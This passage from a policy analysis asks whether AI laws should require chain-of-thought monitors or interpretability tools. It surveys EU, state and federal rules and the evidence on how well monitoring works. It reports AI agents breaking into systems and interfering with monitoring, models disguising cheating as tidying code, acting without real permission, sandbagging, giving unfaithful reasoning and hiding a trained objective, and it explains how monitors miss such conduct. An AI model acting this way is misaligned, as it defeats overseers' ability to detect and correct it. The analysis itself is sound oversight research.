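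Five cases can show what is possible, but not how often it happens. ESC shows that a technique mandate can save lives at a low cost, and scrubbers show that one can steer inventors away from what the public needs. We can't conclude that one mandate in five succeeds, because well-known cases aren't a fair sample. Two of the five mandates never took effect, so we can learn from them only what announcing a mandate does, not how the technique would have performed. We also can't tell from these cases which of the four points matters most. ESC had strong evidence and was easy to verify, so we don't know whether it would have succeeded with only one of these advantages.

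*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) adds up the effects of federal safety standards for cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019. It separates equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily from equipment they fitted because of the standards. The mandatory equipment accounted for 56 percent of the costs and 63 percent of the net benefits, so it did at least as well for its cost as the voluntary equipment. This is much better evidence than a single success, although NHTSA published the analysis of its own rules and had to guess what manufacturers would have done without them. The evidence also comes from an industry whose regulator can find out within a few years whether a device is working, because it has a national record of fatal crashes going back to 1975.

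## Do AI laws require named monitoring or interpretability tools?

AI regulators have no equivalent of NHTSA's record of fatal crashes, and legislators have not yet named a technique that AI developers must use, whereas NHTSA named one for carmakers. At the start of December 2026, no frontier AI law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois required developers to use a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor or an interpretability tool, and the main US federal proposals wouldn't either. But some of these laws and proposals could make a tool compulsory in practice, and one bill would let a cabinet secretary require one in an emergency.

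### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026.

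Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name the tools. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The separate duty to reduce risks has no state-of-the-art wording. The requirement would therefore apply more readily to a CoT monitor used to check whether a model is cheating on a test than to one used to monitor agents at work.

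The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how providers can comply with Article 55. Signing is voluntary. Providers that follow the Code can rely on it to show compliance, while others have to use some other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Unlike Article 55, the chapter mentions chains of thought. Signatories promise to adopt appropriate safety mitigations, but they can choose ones other than the examples the Code lists. One example is filtering out training data that might lead a model's written reasoning to misrepresent how it reached its answer. Another, which the Code groups with "emerging" mitigations, is making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. The chapter also doesn't require anyone to use a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

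A passage about outside evaluators is stricter. Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions and, if available, to those versions' chains of thought. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Signatories don't have to read the chains of thought themselves, and the words "if available" mean they don't have to provide any for a model that doesn't write them.

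Incident reports could show regulators where developers need better tools, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain because it depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

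### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It applies this duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also address the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This requirement is the part of SB 53 most relevant to the July incident. A developer could meet it by describing a CoT monitor, tighter sandboxes or staff who review logs.

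*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and lets the government check it. On this view, naming a tool now would be premature. The approach depends on companies producing useful evidence, though, and a company that doesn't run a monitor has nothing to disclose about how well monitors work.

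New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which is roughly a performance standard. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, and the final law, which takes effect in January 2027, is much closer to California's. Illinois' SB 315 also follows California's law, according to Ziosi, and AEI groups the three state laws together.

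Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI developers, but neither named a monitoring tool. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits. A certifying organisation could have required developers to use a monitoring tool if they wanted that protection. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

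### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would require every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outsider each year to audit its compliance. "Very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a merely large developer would have to show that it follows its framework, but not that the framework is adequate.

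The bill doesn't specify a tool for either review. Organisations that want a verifier's licence would propose their own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and the Department of Commerce would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this system, praised the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Verifiers would also assess a developer's "risk-monitoring", but the bill doesn't define that term.

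The standard that verifiers would apply is weaker than it looks, because safeguards need only ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A monitor that costs $10 million a year would halve the risk, saving $500 million a year on average. Under the Hand formula, leaving it out would be plainly negligent. But the model passes the bill's test without the monitor, because its $50 billion in benefits far exceeds the $1 billion expected loss. The test can help decide whether to release a model, but it is a poor guide to which precautions a developer should take.

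The bill's preemption clause also has a gap. It would bar states from adding requirements for developers on disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting about catastrophic risks. Read literally, this would leave a state free to require CoT monitoring, which is none of the three. But another clause protects state rules on the *use* of AI only if they put no obligations on model development, which suggests that the drafters would not have wanted this. A court might have to decide whether a state could require CoT monitoring.

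The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would override only less strict state laws. Her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

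### Other federal proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to requiring something specific. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems, according to a summary by Benedetto and Lewis (2026). On that summary, the bill prescribes no mechanism, so it is more like a performance standard than a technique mandate. It would have made little difference to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July but didn't know what they were doing.

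Anthropic's draft bill leaves the choice of tools to developers, which is consistent with chief executive Dario Amodei's view that it is too early to mandate interpretability. The bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts, the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near future. The disaster would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses, and it would have to result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts adds that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed did that much harm.

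SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use similar numerical thresholds to define catastrophe. A developer could write a framework around bioweapons and billion-dollar cyberattacks and give little attention to agents that steal a few code repositories. The same monitor might catch both, but neither text requires the developer to look for the smaller harms.

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a "duty of care" that would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could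 not find out what would count as reasonable. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

On the same day, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the outlets did not mention any particular monitoring tool. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

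All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Cruz told reporters that he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

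| Rule | Form | Is a tool named? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Management-based, with a state-of-the-art clause for evaluation | No | In force |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | CoT transparency, as an example only; outside evaluators get access to CoT | In use by signatories |
| California SB 53 | Management-based and disclosure | No | In force |
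| New York RAISE Act | Management-based and disclosure | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Management-based and disclosure | No | Enacted |
| California SB 813 | Certification by private bodies | No | Introduced in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | No | Introduced in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Management-based and disclosure, with outside review | No, but emergency orders could specify safeguards | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
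| AI Kill Switch Act | Close to a performance standard | A shutdown capability, but apparently no mechanism | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Management-based and disclosure, with outside review | No | Private draft |
| Senate duty of care | General duty to take reasonable precautions | No | Talks stalled |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | No | Signed in September 2026 |

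### From company habit to statute

Safety frameworks are an example of a voluntary company practice that became law. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI published its framework in December. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the following February. Some missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them. In July 2025 the EU's Code made having a framework its first commitment, and two months later SB 53 made it a statutory duty in California.

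Governments used the summits to turn a few firms' practice into a shared commitment, and legislators then wrote it into law, with little involvement from courts or insurers. Most of the affected companies already had frameworks by then, so complying required little change and they had less reason to oppose the law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

California had tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability and outside audits, and barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 kept the framework but left out those three requirements, and New York later dropped its own limit on releases. In both states, the surviving requirements were largely things the leading developers were already doing. Two bills are limited evidence, and other factors contributed to SB 1047's defeat,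 but a tool probably has a better chance of being written into law if several developers already use it. Even widespread adoption might not be enough. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, foreign and voluntary rules, finds broad agreement but continuing disputes about definitions and scope, and notes that such details have blocked legislation before.

Legislators had no study showing that developers with frameworks cause fewer accidents. They could reasonably require frameworks anyway, because a framework is cheap to write and SB 53 is partly a way of collecting evidence. This justification would be weaker for a tool that costs millions of dollars a year to run.

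Outside evaluation is also partway from voluntary practice to legal requirement. Several developers already let METR or government institutes test their models, and a Michigan legislator proposed compulsory audits in 2025. OpenAI now supports the independent reviews in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has backed a federal mandate of this kind. A company that already pays for outside evaluation has less to lose from such a rule than a rival that doesn't, which may help explain OpenAI's support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party auditing appeal to both large developers and safety advocates.

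Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring is at an earlier stage. OpenAI requires it internally, and the EU's Code mentions CoT transparency as an example, but developers have not jointly committed to using it.

### How a tool could become compulsory anyway

A developer can make its own rules legally binding by putting them in the framework it publishes under SB 53. If OpenAI included its new rule on CoT monitoring, California could fine it up to $1 million for breaking the rule, but its competitors would have no such duty. OpenAI could still weaken the framework later, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. The risk of fines gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, which is a drawback of any law that enforces companies' own promises.

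In Europe, the wording of Article 55 could have a similar effect across the industry. The Code treats the state of the art as more demanding than best practice. If the leading developers come to read chains of thought in every serious evaluation, and the AI Office recommends it, a provider that doesn't do this would have to explain why its methods still reflect the state of the art. It might have a good answer, for example that its model writes no readable reasoning or that another test catches the same behavior. Article 55 also refers to "standardised" protocols and tools, and chain-of-thought monitoring has no agreed standard yet, so the provider has a stronger case for omitting it now than it may have in a few years.

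Auditors could put more pressure on developers to use a particular tool than the text of the law does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found a developer's safeguards inadequate would recommend corrective actions, which could include a CoT monitor. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another week to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. Both the findings and the opinion would go to the Department of Commerce. The bill sets no penalty for simply rejecting a recommendation, although the department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

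Verifiers would have a reason to recommend too much. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to adopt. Recommending a monitor would protect the verifier at the developer's expense. The eye doctors were in much the same position after *Helling*. However, the developer would choose its own verifier and might look for an undemanding one. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

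The bill also gives officials two more direct ways to require a tool. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, and nothing in the bill clearly stops it from including CoT monitoring. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could also restrict a developer's use of a model, and the restriction could depend on whether "specified safeguards" were in place. For instance, the secretary could forbid OpenAI to run a model as an agent without monitoring its reasoning. The first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Such an order would mandate a technique for one company, but the secretary would first have to determine that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not meet that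 test.

Incident reporting rules, by contrast, give developers a reason not to monitor. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both treat it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, the developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. A developer that installs a good monitor will therefore find and report more incidents than one that never reads its agents' reasoning, and it will leave more records for people who want to sue it. The bill partly offsets this by requiring large developers to send the department regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but those summaries depend on what the developer has chosen to find out.

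A developer could face a negligence suit even if no statute requires monitoring. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, which should include negligence law. A court could then follow *The T.J. Hooper* and hold that the industry had been too slow to use an available device. The Senate's duty of care would have let the commerce secretary raise the same issue before anyone was hurt, and a CoT monitor might have been the easiest precaution for a developer to cite.

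A victim of the July break-in who sued OpenAI in an American federal court generally couldn't prove negligence by showing that OpenAI took better precautions afterward. This rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs, and it usually doesn't stop a plaintiff from pointing to another company's precautions. OpenAI's decision to require CoT monitoring may therefore be more useful to someone who sues one of its competitors over a later incident.

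## How well do the tools that a rule might name work?

Anyone who argues in court or in a legislature that a developer should have used CoT monitoring needs evidence that it works. It works well enough for leading developers to rely on it, especially when the monitor also sees the model's actions. But it works less well on OpenAI's newest flagship than on the previous one, and nobody knows how much it misses in ordinary use. Interpretability tools can detect some things that developers have trained them to recognise, but they can't yet reliably show whether a model has a hidden goal.

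### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor can miss bad behavior or raise false alarms, so a useful score has to count both. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80 percent of the bad cases and leaves alone 90 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

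One study tested monitors of AI models in three ways. In the first, researchers change a task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change affected the model's answer. In the second, the model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took. In the third, a grader establishes a fact about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to infer that fact. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought improved their results further.

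OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. At most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that saw everything both scored lower on Astra than on Sol. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs scored higher on Astra.

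Google and Anthropic have reported similar concerns. According to Davies and Bearman, Google calls monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging compared to past models", although it says Argon's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which belongs to its most powerful class of models, was slightly better than an earlier Mythos model at controlling its written reasoning when told to, at least with the most effective prompt.

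These admissions are credible because they embarrass the companies that made them. We can't tell from them which developer has the biggest problem, since each company used its own tests. OpenAI has published a detailed account of the decline, but a company that had looked less carefully would have had less to report.

### Does the model still need to write its reasoning down?

If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor has nothing to read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this ability by making models answer competition mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, and that Astra had the same rate on problems that would take 30.9 minutes.

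The AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in its training data. Mathematics problems also differ from computer break-ins, which usually take many steps and much trial and error. Still, a more than eightfold increase from one model to the next would matter even if the true figure were half as big.

OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning. Even with reasoning on, Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes most of the fall in the monitoring score to these short and empty chains. When Astra does reason at length, a monitor can read its reasoning almost as well as Sol's, with a few exceptions.

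The model's design may also matter. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", which passes its numbers through the same layers several times before writing the next token and so can do more computation between tokens. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design doesn't explain why Astra has become better at controlling its reasoning, but nobody outside the company can check this by reading Astra's output.

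An inspector who could see a model's design could calculate what researchers at Google call opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation that the model can do without an intermediate step that people can read. It gives an upper limit on how much reasoning the model could do without showing it, but doesn't measure how much it actually does.

### Can people read it?

Davies and Bearman propose scoring legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores after researchers had checked its ratings against human ones. All three developers report something about legibility, but only Google uses a similar measure.

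The AISI found that people could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but that it was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases with no clear meaning, though some of these might make sense to someone who knew the context. The AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning gets harder to read in the later stages of a long task, when an agent is likely to do the most damage. OpenAI's October report about an agent that had interfered with its monitoring included "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the agents' reasoning.

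A language model used as a monitor may be able to interpret text that a person can't. This helps a developer that only wants an alarm, but it is less useful to an inspector, who would have to trust the monitor's translation.

Many outsiders see only a summary of the model's reasoning, produced by the developer's software, rather than the raw text. In the AISI's tests, up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A rule that required developers to give evaluators access to "reasoning" would need to specify whether it meant the raw text or the summary.

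### Does it reflect what the model is doing?

The best-known evidence against trusting a model's stated reasoning is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. A monitor that relied on these models' stated reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

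In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's alignment team disagrees with the many people who concluded that chain-of-thought monitoring was close to useless. The team accepts that written reasoning is often unfaithful, but says this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model could get the right answer without it. On hard tasks, the team argues, the model needs the text as working memory, so the text should be informative. In a 2025 METR experiment with hints that took some effort to use, the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they were using the hints.

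This is a good reply, even though Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned the hints even less often on harder questions. A model can copy a professor's answer to a hard question as easily as to an easy one, so the hint removes the need to reason.

The reply works better for some harms than for others. An agent that breaks into a company's servers has to find a flaw, try it, see what went wrong and try again, and much of this will probably appear in its reasoning, but a model that tells patients what they want to hear doesn't have to work anything out. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, but even when Astra's reasoning was long, it gave what looked like an independent medical justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that looked only at the reasoning would have missed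 evidence that the user could see.

Which tasks are easy also depends on the model. If Astra can do half an hour's mathematics without writing anything, some tasks that required older models to write out their reasoning no longer require it. The argument from necessity is sound, but it covers fewer tasks as new models become able to do more without writing.

No single test establishes whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Researchers can give the model hints to detect justifications it made up afterwards, delete or alter parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or reword it to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests. Anthropic regularly finds some unfaithful reasoning in its models, although less in the more powerful ones. Google's safety reports don't cover faithfulness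 systematically.

### Does the monitor catch harm?

The OpenAI test most relevant to the July incident uses ExploitGym with a decoy server that the model is not supposed to attack. Astra seldom attacked the decoy unprompted, so OpenAI told it to. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. It caught fewer when Astra had information about the monitor, but a monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught them all.

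This is strong evidence that monitoring can detect a conspicuous attack. Behavior that could be innocent is much harder to detect. In another test, OpenAI gives the model a programming task that it can't complete honestly, then has the monitor judge whether the model cheated. Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a restriction. Astra often described the same kind of trick as ordinary tidying of the code, and the monitor was more likely to miss the cheating when Astra's reasoning was short.

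Li, Ma and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026) show that a monitor can do badly when an argument is plausible. They asked three openly available models to analyse code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer.

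For the smallest of the three models, the jury agreed with the human label 42 percent of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. Across all three models, the jury recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, it unanimously accepted a claim that hidden characters in text would make a program write past the end of its memory. This was impossible because all the functions involved stop reading at the same character.

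The study used only 59 tasks, and judging a technical argument differs from noticing a stolen password. The jurors were also not the strongest models available in November 2026. But an agent that does something harmful often has a plausible argument for it. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's review of its own security incidents as evidence that a monitor may fail to flag an activity because it accepts the model's reasoning that the activity is allowed.

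An OpenAI test gives some information about false alarms in ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had both Astra and Sol produce the next step, and ran its monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as severe, for reasons such as using a credential without permission, and 73 of Sol's. Even if all 34 of Astra's flags were mistakes, that would be fewer than 7 severe false alarms per 10,000 tasks. A company with OpenAI's resources can have staff review that many.

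Nobody read all 54,218 responses, so the number of misses is unknown. That makes it harder to interpret the drop from 73 flags for Sol to 34 for Astra. OpenAI takes the drop as evidence that Astra behaves better, but Astra is also harder to monitor, which could also lower the count. For this to explain the whole difference, the monitor's detection rate for severe misbehavior would have to be less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data from cloud storage, which are visible without access to the model's reasoning, but more plausible for subtle deception.

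### Does reading the reasoning add anything?

A monitor could also watch only a model's actions. If that worked as well as monitoring its reasoning, there would be little reason to require access to the reasoning or to worry about keeping it readable.

In OpenAI's tests of Astra, monitors with access to the model's reasoning did substantially better on average than monitors limited to its actions. OpenAI says that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough by themselves, and that the reasoning matters more when a harmful action looks like an honest mistake. For example, if a model did badly on a safety test, nobody could tell from its answers alone whether it had failed on purpose. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch Astra doing this covertly, even with access to the reasoning.

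The AISI found another example in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra often asked for permission before doing something risky, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its actions alone would suggest a misunderstanding, but in some cases its raw reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated.

Reading a model's reasoning sometimes adds nothing to what a monitor could learn from the final answer alone. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like a success for CoT monitoring.

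Reading the reasoning was less useful for Astra than for Sol, and watching the actions was more useful, so the gap between the two methods narrowed. OpenAI's production monitor uses both. A rule that required developers to monitor only "chains of thought" would therefore require less than OpenAI already does. It would make more sense to require monitoring of the whole record, including any reasoning.

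### What an inspector could check

Davies and Bearman suggest one or two things for developers to disclose under each of the five conditions. They score each disclosure from 1 to 5 for how easily an outsider could verify it without trusting the developer, then check what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Ease of outside verification | Who discloses it fully? |
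|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists and the model needs it | Raw reasoning and design details, for qualified outsiders | 5 for the reasoning, 3 for the design | Nobody |
| People can read it | Legibility score | 4 | Nobody |
| It is faithful | Results of several kinds of test | 4 | Nobody |
| The monitor catches harm | Share of harmful behavior that it misses | 3 | Nobody |
| It adds to watching actions | Improvement over an action-only monitor | 2 | All three |

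All three developers make partial disclosures under the first four conditions. The only thing they all disclose fully is what outsiders would find hardest to verify. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, which they discussed with about ten experts, so a one-point difference doesn't mean much, but the general pattern is plausible. To verify how much the reasoning adds, an inspector would need the raw reasoning, the developer's monitor and a set of cases where someone already knew what the model had done.

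An inspector could more easily check whether a monitor is running, which activities it covers and how quickly staff respond to its alarms. The inspector could also plant harmful behavior and see whether anyone noticed. Davies and Bearman cite METR's October 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring as an example of outsiders finding gaps in coverage. This kind of inspection would have found the problem in July, when the monitor was off.

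An inspector couldn't tell from developers' test results whether one developer's monitoring is better than another's, because developers use different tasks, monitors and definitions of the same words. Even within OpenAI's tests, one apparent difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came mostly from two missed cases. Apollo Research measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, but could compare this only with the older GPT-5.5 because it hadn't had access to Sol's chain of thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google's 217-page safety report often gave scores without any way to tell what they meant.

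The cost is also hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all use of Astra with tools, including by customers, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Guan and colleagues identified a further expense. A developer can often get the same performance from a smaller model that reasons for longer, and its reasoning will be easier to monitor, but this takes more computing power. So a regulator who wanted to apply the Hand formula to CoT monitoring would have to ask developers how large the burden is, and would have only a rough idea of how much harm the monitoring prevents.

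### Searching for a planted objective

Interpretability tools could in principle avoid the main weakness of CoT monitoring, because they don't depend on what a model writes. The best-known demonstration is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit known biases in the automatic graders that developers use in training. For example, the graders favored recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

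Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its internal computations and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The exercise showed that outsiders with enough access can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that interpretability tools work, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the graders' biases. They also knew there was something to find, whereas an inspector who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

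A larger comparison in 2026 was less favorable to interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model a wide variety of questions. Some tools that did well when tested on their own didn't help the agent. A regulator who required a tool because it had done well in a laboratory test could therefore be requiring one that doesn't help in practice.

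### Interpretability in practice

Developers have started to use these tools on real models before release. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, which made its good behavior harder to trust. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Reading the model's text alone couldn't have shown how it would behave without the suspicion.

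The specialists who carried out this investigation had to choose which patterns to suppress and judge whether doing so had damaged the model in other ways. Another team might have chosen differently, so it is hard to imagine the investigation as a standard inspection.

Probes are closer to being a standard tool. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise deception in Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. With its threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95 and 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their tests. But on OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks, that false-alarm rate would produce about 540 false alarms, compared with the 34 severe flags that the monitor raised for Astra.

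Google and Anthropic have used probes to detect misuse of their models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short conversations often failed on long ones, and they designed new probes to handle these. They got the best accuracy for the compute used by letting a probe handle the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a language model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that also combines probes with other classifiers. It used about one-fortieth as much compute as a simpler design and refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary requests.

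For some purposes, interpretability tools cost little, are fairly accurate and are already in use. For these purposes, such as detecting requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, a developer can collect thousands of examples and test a probe against them, but nobody has thousands of natural examples of a model with a secret goal that its developer doesn't share.

Even an accurate probe may not reveal a model's inner workings. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a flaw in a program. The probes did well, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well. Removing the pattern that one probe had found changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when the researchers removed a random pattern, so the probe's pattern probably affected the answer. In their experiment on appeals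 to authority, seven methods failed to find a compact mechanism behind the model's behavior, though they point out that this doesn't prove there isn't one.

An inspector with access to a model's activations could run the developer's probe on new examples and count its mistakes, which would be a better test than most of those available for CoT monitoring. Comparing developers would be harder. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a probe trained on Claude can't be used on Gemini. Each developer would have to train its own, and an inspector could compare only their error rates on a shared set of examples, but no such set has become standard. Comparing sparse autoencoders would be harder still, because two developers may end up with different lists of features and have no agreed way to match them.

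### Is it still too early to require interpretability?

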